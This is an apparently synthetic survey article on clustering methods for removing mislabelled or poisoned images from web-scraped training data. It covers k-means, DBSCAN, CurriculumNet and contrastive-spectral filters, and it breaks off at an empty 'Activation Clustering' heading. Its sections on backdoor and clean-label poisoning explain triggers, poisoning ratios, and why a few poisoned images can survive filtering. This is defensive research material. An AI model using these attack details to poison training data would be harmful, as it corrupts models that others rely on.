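# Unsupervised clustering for filtering poisoned or noisy web-scraped training images

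## Web-scraped images, their faults, and how k-means groups them

Clustering automatically sorts data points into groups whose members resemble one another. It is unsupervised, meaning it needs no labeled examples. To filter images scraped from the web, dataset builders group them by visual similarity and discard the groups, or stray images outside any group, that seem not to belong. A person can check thousands of images by eye, but scraped datasets contain millions and, in recent years, billions.

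Developers use these collections to train neural networks such as image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it learns something false from a picture of a lipstick labelled "lighter". Most such mistakes are accidental, but someone may have introduced a few deliberately to make the trained network produce a particular error.

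### Queries and captions as labels

The simplest way to build a labelled image dataset without labelling by hand is to type each label into a search engine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, did this for the 1,000 categories of ILSVRC 2012, a benchmark of hand-checked images. They turned the category names into 1,631 queries and sent these to Google Image Search and Flickr. Flickr supplied up to 2,000 images per query and Google usually 600 to 1,000. After they dropped dead links and small pictures and set some images aside for testing, 2,439,574 training images remained. Each image took its label from the query that returned it, so every image kept from a search for "tree frog" was labelled as a tree frog, whatever it showed.

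Researchers can spot some ambiguous search terms in advance. "Crane" means both a bird and a machine, and the benchmark has a category for each, so Li and colleagues searched for "crane bird" for the first and "crane truck" and "crane tower" for the second. Nobody can foresee every such ambiguity across a thousand categories, and a well-chosen query can still return irrelevant pictures.

Other datasets are lists of image links and captions. A program builds the list by going through stored copies of web pages and recording each image's address and the text attached to it. The dataset's makers publish only this list, so anyone who wants to train a model must download the images from their original sites. The caption serves as the label, but a photograph of a frog may well be captioned "our holiday, day three", so captions are less closely tied to what an image shows than search queries are.

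### Noise and poison

Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, divide accidental errors by whether the image belongs to any class in the dataset. In-distribution noise consists of mislabelled images that belong to another class, such as a tower crane labelled "crane bird" in WebVision, which has a class for the machine. Out-of-distribution noise consists of images that belong to no class, such as the logo of a firm called Crane. Relabelling can fix only in-distribution noise, yet most methods for training on noisy labels assumed that every mislabelled image belonged to another class in the dataset. That assumption looks poor for scraped data. When Albert and colleagues checked samples from 50 WebVision classes by hand, they found more than four times as many out-of-distribution images as mislabelled in-distribution ones.

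In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters part of the training data to change what the trained model does. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) surveys the best-known kind, the backdoor. A network with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Its owner therefore won't notice the backdoor by testing the network on ordinary images.

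In the original attack, the attacker picks a target class, adds the trigger to images from other classes, and relabels them as the target. Guo and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which the trigger was a small pattern of pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit, and a 7 with the pattern was labeled 1. With one training image in ten poisoned, the pattern produced the wrong answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.17%. Chen and colleagues used a far smaller share of poisoned images. They blended a pair of black-framed glasses into photographs of faces, replacing each affected pixel with λ times the trigger plus (1 − λ) times the original, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how visible the glasses are. Poisoning about one image in 10,000 gave them a success rate above 90%.

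Checking labels cannot detect a clean-label backdoor, because the attacker puts the trigger on images that belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. This attack is harder than one that uses wrong labels, because a network can learn to recognise a stop sign by the sign itself and ignore the sticker used as the trigger. The attacker therefore has to make the trigger easier to learn than the object, for example by slightly distorting the object.

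Another kind of clean-label poison uses no trigger. The attacker wants the network to classify one particular test image, such as a photograph of a certain dog, as a cat. He subtly alters a few cat pictures so that they still look like cats but the network represents them much as it represents the dog, then adds them to the training data with correct labels. Training then puts the dog's photograph on the cats' side of the decision boundary. The network still classifies other dogs as dogs, and the owner has no pattern to search for.

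In their survey, Guo and colleagues distinguish altered-label from clean-label attacks by who labels the data, which in a clean-label attack is the legitimate trainer. This distinction is less clear for scraped data, because an attacker who publishes a picture with a caption has in effect written its label. They also expect altered-label attacks to fail if the trainer inspects the data, since mislabelled images are easy to spot. This is less reassuring for a scraped dataset, where wrong labels are common and another one need not indicate an attack.

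The poisoning ratio is the poisoned share of the whole training set, and the class poisoning ratio is the poisoned share of one class. The class poisoning ratio matters more for a filter that works class by class, and it can be much higher. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes of 1,000 clean images each, and an attacker adds 1,100 poisoned images to one class. The poisoning ratio is about 0.1%, but the class poisoning ratio for that class is about 52%.

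### Embeddings

An algorithm that groups similar images needs a measure of the distance between two images, which can be computed from their pixels. To find near-copies, Li and colleagues shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels, compressed the result to 500 numbers with principal component analysis (a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most), and measured distances between those lists. They then deleted the 5,000 training images closest to their validation and test images. Pixel distances are adequate for matching copies of one photograph, but not for matching photographs of different tractors in different fields, because the pixels have little in common even though the subject is the same.

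Images are therefore compared by their embeddings. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An embedding is the list produced by a chosen layer, usually a late one, and may contain several hundred or a few thousand numbers. A network that has learned to tell tractors from frogs must give less weight to the field and the weather, so two tractors should get nearby embeddings. Each embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The distance between two points is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

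### The k-means algorithm

K-means divides points into k groups, where the user fixes k beforehand. Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, state the aim as choosing k centres that make the following sum as small as possible:

φ = Σₓ min꜀ ‖x − c‖²

For each point x, take the squared distance to whichever centre c is nearest, and add these up over all points. No practical method is known that always finds the best centres. In practice nearly everyone uses a procedure known as Lloyd's algorithm, which begins with k provisional centres, often k data points picked at random, and alternates between two steps:

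1. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
2. Move every centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase φ, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the loop comes to rest.

Six points on a line can illustrate k-means. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent clean images, and 10 and 11 represent bad ones. The algorithm uses k = 2 and starts with centres at 1 and 4.

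| Round | First group | Second group | New centres | φ after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 10, 11 | 1.5 and 7 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 11 | 2.5 and 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 11 | 2.5 and 10.5 | 5.5 |

In the first round, the value 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, so it is grouped with the bad points. Those points move their group's centre to 7. In the second round, 3 and 4 are closer to the other centre, so they join its group. After that the groups stop changing, and the algorithm has separated the clean points from the bad ones without using any labels.

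When k-means divides a class in two, the split by itself is not evidence that anything is wrong with the class. Without 10 and 11, k-means run from the same starting centres groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 3.5. It splits this clean set because with k = 2 it returns two groups whatever the data look like. A large drop in φ is not evidence of bad points either. Going from one group to two cuts φ by 94% when the bad points are present (from 90.8 to 5.5) and by 80% when they are absent (from 5 to 1). More groups always allow a smaller φ, down to zero when each point has its own group.

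The result can also depend on the starting centres. If the six values are split into three groups starting from 1, 10 and 11, the loop stops at once with {1, 2, 3, 4}, {10} and {11}, for which φ = 5. The grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {10, 11} would have given 1.5. Arthur and Vassilvitskii point out that Lloyd's algorithm can do arbitrarily badly because of its starting centres, and they propose spreading them out. The first centre is a random data point, and each later one is a data point drawn with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. On average, φ is then at most 8(ln k + 2) times the best possible value. This guarantee is loose, but plain k-means has none. On artificial data with 25 well-separated groups, the average φ was about 48,000 with ordinary random starts and about 16 with spread-out starts.

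A side effect of this is that remote points are likely to become centres. If the first centre in the six-point example is 1, the second is 10 or 11 with probability 181/195, about 93%. This helps a filter when the remote points are bad images, but an unusual, legitimate photograph that is equally remote is just as likely to become a centre.

*Clustering*, a chapter in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, describes two further limits of k-means. Because the method minimises squared distances to cluster centres, it works well on compact, roughly round groups but poorly on long or curved ones. Distances also become inflated in spaces with very many dimensions, such as those of embeddings, so reducing the number of dimensions before clustering can help. K-means handles large collections well, and a variant that updates the centres from small random batches is even faster, usually with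 only a slight loss of quality.

### Density-based clustering

Another family of methods looks for crowded regions and determines the number of groups from the data. DBSCAN, the standard example, takes a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. In scikit-learn's description, a core point has at least that many other points within the radius. Core points within reach of one another form a cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point, and all remaining points are outliers.

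On the same six values, with a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two neighbours, the algorithm makes 2 and 3 core points and adds 1 and 4 to their cluster as edge points. It marks 10 and 11 as outliers because they have only one neighbour each. Without 10 and 11, it returns one cluster and no outliers. It does not split the clean values, which is an advantage over k-means for filtering.

The result depends heavily on the settings, though. With a radius of 0.5 all six values are outliers, and with a radius of 6 they all merge into one cluster. If there is a third bad value at 12, then 11 becomes a core point and the three bad values form their own cluster, so a filter that discards only outliers would keep them all. An attacker who plants many similar images produces a cluster like this, as does a web page that a thousand other sites have copied.

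OPTICS and HDBSCAN rely less on a single radius. OPTICS orders the points so that neighbours stay together and records how far each point lies from the dense region before it. The user can then identify clusters of different densities from the ordering and distances. HDBSCAN in effect runs a version of DBSCAN at every radius. For both methods, the user must still choose the size below which a group counts as noise.

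### Measures of separation, removal and harm

The silhouette score measures how well separated a set of clusters is. For one point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all points. A score near 1 means that the clusters are far apart, and a score near 0 that they overlap. Negative values, down to −1, belong to points that sit closer to a neighbouring cluster than to their own. In the six-point example the score is 0.82. For the meaningless split of 1, 2, 3, 4 it is 0.47, clearly lower but nowhere near 0, so a user has to choose a threshold, and the choice is not obvious. High scores are also harder to reach in many dimensions, where distances grow more alike. The score needs no labels, which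 is its appeal, and for the same reason it cannot tell a poisoned cluster from a harmless one.

Judging a filter requires a test set in which the bad images are known. The removal rate is the share of bad images the filter removes, and the false-removal rate is the share of clean images it removes by mistake. The survey by Guo and colleagues uses the true-positive rate, which is the removal rate, and the true-negative rate, which is one minus the false-removal rate. If a class has 1,000 images, 50 of them bad, and a filter removes 60 images, 45 of them bad, its removal rate is 90% and its false-removal rate is 15 in 950, or 1.6%. A low false-removal rate matters more when bad images are rarer. At the same rates, in a class of 1,000 with only 5 bad images, the filter would discard about 16 clean images to remove 4 or 5 bad ones.

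A third measure, used for poison, is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's test inputs for which the trained model gives the attacker's intended answer. For a backdoor, those inputs are images from every class except the target class, each with the trigger added. For poison aimed at a single image, experimenters repeat the attack on many different targets and count the successes.

An attack can still succeed often after a filter removes most of the poisoned images. If a million images include 1,000 poisoned ones and a filter removes 90% of them, 100 remain, or about one in 10,000. At that proportion, the glasses trigger worked more than 90% of the time. This result comes from one face recognition experiment and may not hold for other data, but it is reason enough to ask for the attack success rate after filtering as well as the number of poisoned images caught.

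### Four assumptions behind a clustering filter

Clustering can clean a dataset only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail even without an attacker. Similar images must have nearby embeddings, clean images must be the majority of the group being clustered, bad images must lie apart from clean ones, and some rule must identify the bad cluster.

Images of the same subject can end up far apart when the network responds to something other than the subject. WebVision's Google images tend to show a large, clear object against a plain background, while its Flickr images have varied backgrounds and sometimes a small object. A network sensitive to backgrounds may place a studio shot of a car wheel closer to a studio shot of a dinner plate than to a car wheel on a muddy street. Clustering the "car wheel" class would then group its images by photographic style.

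Correctly labelled images are not the majority in every WebVision category. Three annotators checked each of 200 images per category, and at least two of them accepted the label for 199 of the "tractor" images but only 24 of the "lighter" images. The alternative names for "lighter" include "light", which probably explains many of the errors. The largest cluster in that class is unlikely to be cigarette lighters, so a filter that keeps only the largest cluster would probably discard most of them.

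Bad images don't lie apart from good ones when the wrong label is close to the right one. "Brambling", another of the WebVision queries, is a small finch, and a careless photographer may give the same name to a chaffinch, its close relative. An embedding that puts all finches together will put the chaffinch among the bramblings, where no clustering method will pick it out. When applied to poisoned images, this third assumption is called latent separability. It means that the poisoned and clean images of one class form separate clusters in the network's embeddings, which an attacker has every reason to prevent.

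The rule for deciding which cluster is bad is easy to overlook because the answer is already known in worked examples. If someone searched only for "crane", k-means with k = 2 might separate the birds from the machines perfectly, but nothing in the two clusters would indicate which one to delete. A common rule is to delete the smaller one. This works if the dataset's maker wanted the kind of crane that is more popular on the web. Otherwise, it deletes every correct image in the class.

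## Removing mislabelled images from search results, since 2004

Image search engines in 2004 compared a query with an image's file name and the text near it on the web page, not with the image itself. Often more than half of the results looked unrelated to the query, and the relevant ones were scattered through the list rather than ranked first. Researchers who wanted training images from these engines assumed that relevant results look alike and errors do not. Pictures of camels share a hump and a long neck, while the maps, cigarette packets and book covers that a search for "camel" also returns have little in common with camels or with one another. Whatever recurs in the results should therefore be the object. This assumption requires the bad images to differ from each other as well as from the clean ones.

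### Visual topics and ambiguous names

In 2005 Fergus, Fei-Fei and colleagues, in *Learning object categories from Google's image search*, tried to learn what an object looks like from its name alone, using the raw results of a search. They extended pLSA (probabilistic latent semantic analysis), a technique for finding topics in text. To apply it to pictures, a program cuts small patches out of every image and sorts similar patches into types known as visual words. An image then resembles a document in which each word occurs a certain number of times. The model assumes a fixed number of hidden topics and fits

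P(w | d) = Σ_z P(w | z) P(z | d)

Here P(w | d) is the share of visual word w among the patches of image d, P(w | z) is how common that word is in topic z, and P(z | d) is how much of the image belongs to topic z. A search for "motorbike" might yield one topic where wheels and handlebars are common, and others where leaves or lettering are common. Images with a large share of the motorbike topic move up the ranking and the rest move down. This is soft clustering, since an image can belong partly to several groups.

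Plain pLSA ignores the positions of image patches. Fergus and colleagues added these positions to the model in a way that does not depend on the object's location or size in the image. They report that the model handles objects that vary greatly in appearance and a large proportion of unrelated search results. Its topics are unlabelled, so a further rule must select the one that represents the object.

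Animals are harder, because one name covers many appearances. A search for "monkey" returns vervets, spider monkeys and rhesus monkeys, as well as a member of a band. In *Animals on the Web*, Berg and Forsyth (2006) therefore first grouped images by the text near them. They ran an ordinary web search, which gave them more pages than an image search would, and found topics in the text of those pages. For each topic, they collected the images whose nearby text fitted it best. A person then marked which of these clusters showed the intended sense of the word, which takes little work when there are only a few clusters. The images in the accepted clusters became examples, and every other image received votes according to how well its colour, shape and texture matched them.

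In 2007, Schroff, Zisserman and Criminisi removed the need for that person in *Harvesting Image Databases from the Web*. For a class such as "penguin", they downloaded web pages and ranked the images by their surrounding text and metadata. They then trained a visual classifier on the top-ranked images and used it to rank all the images again. The method involves little grouping and relies on the text to supply a mostly correct sample, which is reasonable for penguins. For "crane", images from pages about birds and pages about building sites might rank equally high, and the classifier would learn a mixture of the two.

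Ambiguous names contradict the original belief directly. The wrong results for "crane" look just as alike as the right ones.

### Groups of wrong images and single wrong images

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Web Images for Dataset Construction*, distinguish group noise, the many wrong images that a bad query returns, from individual noise, single images that the search engine returns by mistake. Their system produces a lot of group noise because it searches for many phrases instead of one word. To collect varied pictures of horses, it looks up phrases containing "horse" in the Google Books Ngrams corpus, a record of word sequences in printed books. It finds "jumping horse" and "walking horse", but also "sea horse" and "betting horse".

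When the goal is to collect images of horses, a search for "sea horse" returns many images of sea horses instead. A filter that discards only outliers would keep this cluster, so removing it requires judging the group as a whole. A stray piece of clip art among images of jumping horses has to be removed individually. Yao and colleagues credit Hua and colleagues with an earlier system that used clustering to remove wrong groups and a separate, propagation-based method to remove single wrong images.

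Yao and colleagues treated the images for each phrase as a group, so they did not need to cluster them. They tested whether a simple classifier could tell a phrase's top images from random pictures. A phrase like "betting horse" tends to fail this test because its images have no consistent look. They then measured how far each phrase was from "horse", using how often the two terms appeared on the same web page and the distance between the average features of their first few image results. Each average is equivalent to a k-means centre. For the remaining phrases, they trained a classifier that could reject whole groups as well as single images, and required at least a set share of the images in every good group to be correct.

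In the 2010s researchers also objected that clustering required too much computation. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Visual Knowledge from the Internet*, grant that clustering handles visual variety and can reject outliers by their distance from the cluster centres, but say that k-means does not scale to their problem. Web images lack bounding boxes (rectangles marking the object's location), so the object could occupy any region of the image. Each image therefore contributes millions of data points, most of them background.

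They instead downloaded 120 images per phrase, kept the 100 that best matched detectors trained on the same images, and fine-tuned a neural network on these. They then removed training images at random, with a probability of

max(0, 2 − exp(|S₁ − S₂|))

where S₁ and S₂ are the network's scores for two classes. An image with equal scores always goes, and one whose scores differ by more than about 0.69 always stays.

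The objection holds for regions but much less for whole-image embeddings, which give k-means only one point per image.

### CurriculumNet

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *CurriculumNet*, clustered such embeddings for all 2.4 million WebVision images. They wanted to rank the images of each class from probably clean to probably noisy, rather than delete any, and train a network in that order, as a school curriculum goes from easy to hard. The ranking takes five steps.

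1. Train a network on the whole dataset with its raw labels, and use one of its late layers to embed every image.
2. Within each class, compute the squared distance between every pair of images. Sort these distances and take the value 60% of the way up as a radius, d_c.
3. Give each image a density, ρ, which is the number of images of its class within d_c.
4. Give each image a second number, δ, its distance to the nearest image of higher density. The densest image has no such neighbour, so it receives the largest distance in its place and becomes the centre of the class.
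5. Run k-means on the distances to this centre to divide the class into three subsets. The densest counts as clean, the next as noisy and the sparsest as highly noisy.

The radius is very wide. Because 60% of all distances in the class fall below it, an average image has about 60% of its class within the radius, so ρ measures how central an image is more than how crowded its surroundings are. Suppose that 80% of a class form one tight group and the other 20% form a second group far away. No image in the smaller group can then have more than 20% of the class within the radius, however tightly that group is packed. This helps if the smaller group is a thousand copies of a logo, which DBSCAN would keep as a cluster, but does harm if it shows the same bird in winter plumage.

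Guo, Huang and colleagues first trained the network on the clean subsets of all classes. When it stopped improving, they added the noisy subsets, and later half of the highly noisy images, giving the added images half the weight of the clean ones. They compared this schedule with simpler ones. In the table, the top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's top prediction is wrong, and the top-5 error is the share for which its top five predictions are all wrong.

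| Training images | Top-1 error on WebVision | Top-5 error on WebVision |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 30.16% | 12.43% |
| Clean subset only | 30.28% | 12.98% |
| Clean, then noisy | 28.44% | 11.38% |
| Clean, then noisy, then highly noisy | 27.91% | 10.82% |

Using the clustering only to delete images did not help. A network trained on the clean subset alone did slightly worse than one trained on everything, and the whole gain came from the training order and the weights. Including the highly noisy images improved accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. Using all of them instead of half gave a top-1 error of 28.33%, hardly better than using none, and differences this small may be due to chance.

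The choice of clustering method mattered much more for deleting images than for ordering them, because a curriculum still uses the images it leaves out at first. When Guo, Huang and colleagues formed the three subsets with k-means instead of the density ranking, training on the clean subset alone gave a top-5 error of 16.6%, compared with 12.98% with the density ranking. Training on all three k-means subsets in order gave 11.5%, close to the result with the density ranking.

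To check how clean the subsets were, a second network, trained on ImageNet, classified WebVision's images. Its top prediction differed from the label for 52% of them. The reported noise rates for the three subsets are 65%, 39% and 15%, an order that makes sense only if these are shares of correct labels, listed from cleanest to noisiest, or noise rates listed from noisiest to cleanest. In the "clean" subset, the prediction and label therefore differed for 35% of images on the first reading and 15% on the second.

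The classes with the fewest correct labels gained most from the curriculum. Where the second network accepted only 10% to 20% of the labels, performance rose by 7.7%. This is surprising because looking for the dense centre of a class is supposed to depend on clean images being the majority. The result may be partly because the second network rejected many correct labels, and partly because correct images can remain the densest group even when outnumbered, if the errors are scattered. Across all 1,000 classes, top-5 results improved in 668 and got worse in 195.

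### The WebVision survey

How scattered the errors are depends on their kind. In 2021, Albert and colleagues hand-checked three random samples of 2,000 images from mini-WebVision, which has about 66,000 images and covers the first 50 classes of WebVision. They first looked for images that did not match their label, then checked whether the true class of each was in the dataset. They found that most of the noise was out-of-distribution.

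| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1,441 | 1,440 | 1,335 | 70.3% |
| Out-of-distribution noise | 460 | 429 | 573 | 24.4% |
| In-distribution noise | 98 | 130 | 91 | 5.3% |

The share of out-of-distribution noise is uncertain even with 6,000 images checked, because it ranges from about 21% to 29% between rounds. Chance alone would seldom move a random sample of 2,000 more than two points from the true share, so the checkers' standards probably shifted. The 50 classes are also unusual, since many are species of birds, amphibians and sea creatures. If "one of the dataset's own" meant these 50, mislabelled pictures from WebVision's other 950 classes counted as out-of-distribution, and the full dataset would have a larger share of in-distribution noise.

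The result also does not carry over to all scraped datasets. Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from clothing databases, has high levels of in-distribution noise, because its mislabelled pictures nearly always show some other garment.

Albert and colleagues detect both kinds of noise from a classifier's predictions, without clustering the embeddings. They average the given label with the network's prediction and compute −log Σ y², where y runs over the averaged probabilities of all classes. If the network puts all its probability on the given label, the value is 0. If it puts all of it on a different class, two classes get one half each and the value is log 2, or 0.69. If it spreads its probability evenly over all classes, as it should with a logo, the value for 100 classes is about 1.36. Images with low values keep their labels, and those with middle values take the network's label.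 For images with high values, the network is trained towards an even spread over all classes.

### Clustering the two kinds of noise separately

Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise*, moved the detection to a stage before the classifier exists. CurriculumNet's embeddings came from a network trained on the wrong labels that the clustering was meant to expose. The 2022 method avoids this by learning its embeddings without labels, through contrastive learning. Each training step takes a batch of B images and makes two altered versions of each, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network must give the two versions similar embeddings, u′ and u″, and keep them away from those of the other images. It does so by reducing

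−(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(u″ᵢ, u′ᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(u″ₖ, u′ᵢ)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) and τ is a constant, set to 0.2. The fraction nears 1 when an image resembles its own second version far more than it resembles anything else in the batch.

Two frogs look enough alike that training also draws them together, so frogs end up in a compact region. An out-of-distribution image resembles few others in the dataset, so nothing holds it in place and training pushes it away from the other images. Albert and colleagues argue, from intuition rather than proof, that such images therefore spread out on one side of the space while the classes gather on the other. To test this, they replaced part of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with images from a low-resolution copy of ImageNet. A flat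 boundary could separate the two sources with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 96.0% when the foreign images came from Places365, a set of scenes with less variety.

The separated images still don't form neat clusters, because the out-of-distribution side is so thinly spread. The second stage is a spectral embedding, which replaces distances with connections. The program links each image to 50 neighbours and gives each link the strength

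S_ij = s(uᵢ, uⱼ)³

The cube weakens poor matches, so that a similarity of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.73 but one of 0.5 only 0.125. With D a diagonal matrix that holds the total link strength of each image, the program computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes 20 of the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, leaving out the very smallest. Each image gets one number from each eigenvector, and strongly connected images get similar numbers. Since every image has the same number of neighbours however remote they are, sparse regions contract and can show up as clusters. The program does this for the whole dataset at once. A tower crane filed under "crane bird" therefore connects to the machines in the other class.

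In the third stage, the program runs OPTICS on one class at a time. Albert and colleagues expect each class to contain a dense cluster of clean images, a second cluster of out-of-distribution images, and outliers. They treat the outliers as in-distribution noise, since a few tower cranes have no similar images to connect to among the birds. No single setting suits every class, so the program tries neighbourhoods of 25, 50 and 75 images and keeps the result with the fewest outliers among those with at least two clusters.

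The program identifies the bad cluster by measuring the average distance between the members of each cluster in the original contrastive embeddings. It treats the cluster with the largest average distance as out-of-distribution. This rule works when the errors are more varied than the correct images. It fails for Yao's sea horses, which form a tighter group than horses in many poses and settings, and it would also miss deliberate poison made of near-identical images.

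The final classifier trains on all three sets. Clean images keep their labels. For each outlier, the network predicts the class of two altered versions of the image, and a sharpened average of the predictions replaces the label. Out-of-distribution images get no label. The program clusters them again separately, and a contrastive objective trains the network to give images in the same cluster similar embeddings, so it can still learn edges, textures and shapes from them.

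Albert and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using a version of CIFAR-100 in which 40% of the images were out-of-distribution and 20% had a random wrong label. Every row but the first includes mixup, which means training on blends of two images and their labels.

| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 58.94% |
| Mixup | 59.54% |
| Mixup and contrastive objective, no noise detection | 62.83% |
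| Clusters from raw contrastive embeddings: relabel outliers, delete out-of-distribution images | 54.81% |
| Clusters after spectral embedding: relabel and delete | 61.83% |
| The same with the contrastive objective | 64.51% |
| Relabel outliers, reuse out-of-distribution images | 65.22% |
| The same with equal numbers of each set in every batch | 67.62% |

Clustering the raw embeddings produced a worse classifier than no cleaning, and the spectral embedding added seven points. Reusing the out-of-distribution images instead of deleting them added only 0.7 points. The total gain over plain training was 8.7 points, of which 3.9 came without any noise detection. The strongest competing method in this setting was Robust Representation Learning (RRL), which compares each image with typical members of its class and reached 66.04%.

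The margin was small on real scraped data. An ensemble of two networks trained with the method classified 80.24% of mini-WebVision's test images correctly, compared with 75.44% for training with mixup alone, 78.76% for the 2021 detector with two networks, and 80.04% for ScanMix, which also clusters self-supervised embeddings.

The spectral embedding and three runs of OPTICS were practical on an ordinary desktop processor, taking 93 seconds for 50,000 images and 79 minutes for a million images in 1,000 classes. These times exclude training the contrastive network for 2,000 passes through the data, which takes more computation.

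### More accurate detection and a worse classifier

The same group later abandoned the clustering step. In *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) kept the contrastive embeddings but fitted the flat boundary between in- and out-of-distribution images directly. They used an existing detector, PLS, to label examples for both sides. PLS relies on the small-loss rule, which treats images that a network still fits badly early in training as suspect, because correct labels are easier to fit than wrong ones at that stage. PLS mislabels some images, but most of these mistakes have little effect on the boundary because a flat boundary cannot bend around individual images.

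They tested this on the Controlled Noisy Web Labels dataset, which replaces a chosen share of a clean collection with wrong images that people picked out of web search results. The boundary was less sharp on these images than on artificially corrupted data. The search engine had returned each wrong image for a reason, so the image often had something in common with the class. Embeddings from earlier layers of the network separated the correct images from the wrong ones better. In 2022 the group had reported over 99% separation on the same kind of web noise. The later study used a different contrastive method and tested the boundary on images that were not used to fit it, which may explain the difference.

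The new detector found more of the noise than PLS did, yet a classifier trained only on the images it accepted was less accurate.

| Images removed before training | Accuracy at 20% noise | Accuracy at 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Those PLS rejects | 59.5% | 45.1% |
| Those beyond the boundary fitted to PLS's verdicts | 58.6% | 41.3% |
| Exactly the wrong ones | 60.2% | 46.2% |

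The last row shows that a perfect filter improved results by 3.3 points at 20% noise and 7.7 points at 80%. At 20% noise, no method that only deletes images could have helped much in this test.

Albert and colleagues examined the clean images that the boundary excluded. Most showed the object by itself on a plain black or white background. Contrastive learning had grouped these images by background regardless of the object, so a correctly labelled photograph of a vase on white lay among product photographs of unrelated things. Signs of this had already appeared in the 2022 clusters, where one supposedly out-of-distribution WebVision cluster consisted of images with white backgrounds and another of images with black ones. These excluded images are some of the most useful for training a classifier because they show only the object.

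PLS recovers most of these images because a network learns them easily. Albert and colleagues therefore switched between the two detectors after every pass through the data. In a fuller training procedure that also relabels images, this raised accuracy from 62.30% with PLS alone to 64.20% at 20% noise, and from 48.71% to 49.73% at 80%. Despite its blind spot, the boundary by itself was slightly better than PLS in that procedure at 20% and 40% noise, but it was worse at 60% and 80%.

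The 2024 study also compares the 2022 clustering method with others on this dataset, partly with figures from earlier papers.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup only | 49.10% | 46.40% | 40.58% | 33.58% |
| PropMix (small loss, two networks) | 61.24% | 56.22% | 52.84% | 43.42% |
| Clustering, 2022 | 61.56% | 59.94% | 54.92% | 45.62% |
| PLS | 63.25% | 60.42% | 55.34% | 48.03% |
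| PLS alternating with the boundary | 64.43% | 61.14% | 57.18% | 49.53% |

Clustering performs much better than mixup and slightly worse than PLS, which doesn't use clusters. For this dataset, which has hardly any in-distribution noise, the 2022 method replaced OPTICS with a simpler clustering, a Gaussian mixture (two bell-shaped groups) fitted to all the embedded images at once. The table is therefore more a test of the embeddings than of the class-by-class clustering.

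Later work on detection has largely defined the problem without clusters. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) defines a detector as a function that scores each pair of image and label, with a higher score meaning the label is more likely to be wrong. It concentrates on scores from ordinary classifier training and excludes methods that need a special training procedure for detecting noise, which probably rules out a pipeline with its own contrastive network. Scores have a practical advantage over clusters because the user can decide how many images to discard. But according to the benchmark, the quality of scores from training depends heavily on how well the classifier performs, so its settings need careful tuning.

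### Rare but correct images

Density, distance from a centre and cluster size all measure how common an appearance is, not whether the label is right. A filter based on them removes a correctly labelled image that looks unusual for the same reason that it removes a mislabelled one. Guo, Huang and colleagues regard telling mislabelled images from hard ones as the main difficulty in all noise cleaning, and point out that the hard ones are critical to improving a model.

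The usual measures barely change when a filter removes a rare kind of correct image. Suppose a class contains 1,000 correct pictures of a gull, 20 of which show the brown, speckled young bird. A filter that deletes exactly those 20 has a false-removal rate of only 2%, even though the class has lost one of its two plumages. Accuracy on a test set with the same proportions would hardly fall either. The damage becomes noticeable only when someone uses the classifier where young gulls are common, such as on a beach in late summer.

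Repeated selection makes this worse. A system that keeps the images closest to those it has already accepted, retrains on them and selects again will converge on one typical view. Yao and colleagues blame such loops for the bias of automatically built datasets, though hand-built collections are strongly biased too. They compared the aeroplane images in four hand-built collections. One showed aeroplanes mostly in flight, another far off at an airport, a third from the side and the fourth at close range. Classifiers trained on one such collection usually do poorly on another.

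CurriculumNet keeps suspect images at a lower weight, which limits the loss of correctly labelled ones. For their 2022 method, Albert and colleagues suggest having a person mark the clusters in the OPTICS ordering and look at a few random images from each before deciding how to treat it. Anyone who knows gulls would quickly recognise a cluster of young ones and keep it. This check would miss a single unusual photograph, because OPTICS leaves it among the outliers. The method then replaces its correct label with the guess of a network that has so far learned only from typical pictures.

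## Clustering as a filter for poisoned images, 2018–2023

The poisoned images in a backdoor attack usually share a trigger, unlike the errors in search results, which are mostly scattered. From 2018, researchers tried to use this similarity, expecting the poisoned images in a class to form their own cluster.

These filters begin by training a network on the suspect data. The faulty training helps because a small sticker barely changes an image's pixels, and only a network that has learned the backdoor gives the sticker enough weight to move the image's embedding. Albert and colleagues, by contrast, later avoided embeddings learned from wrong labels. The owner uses the trained network to inspect the data, then repairs that network or trains a new one.

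### Activation Clustering

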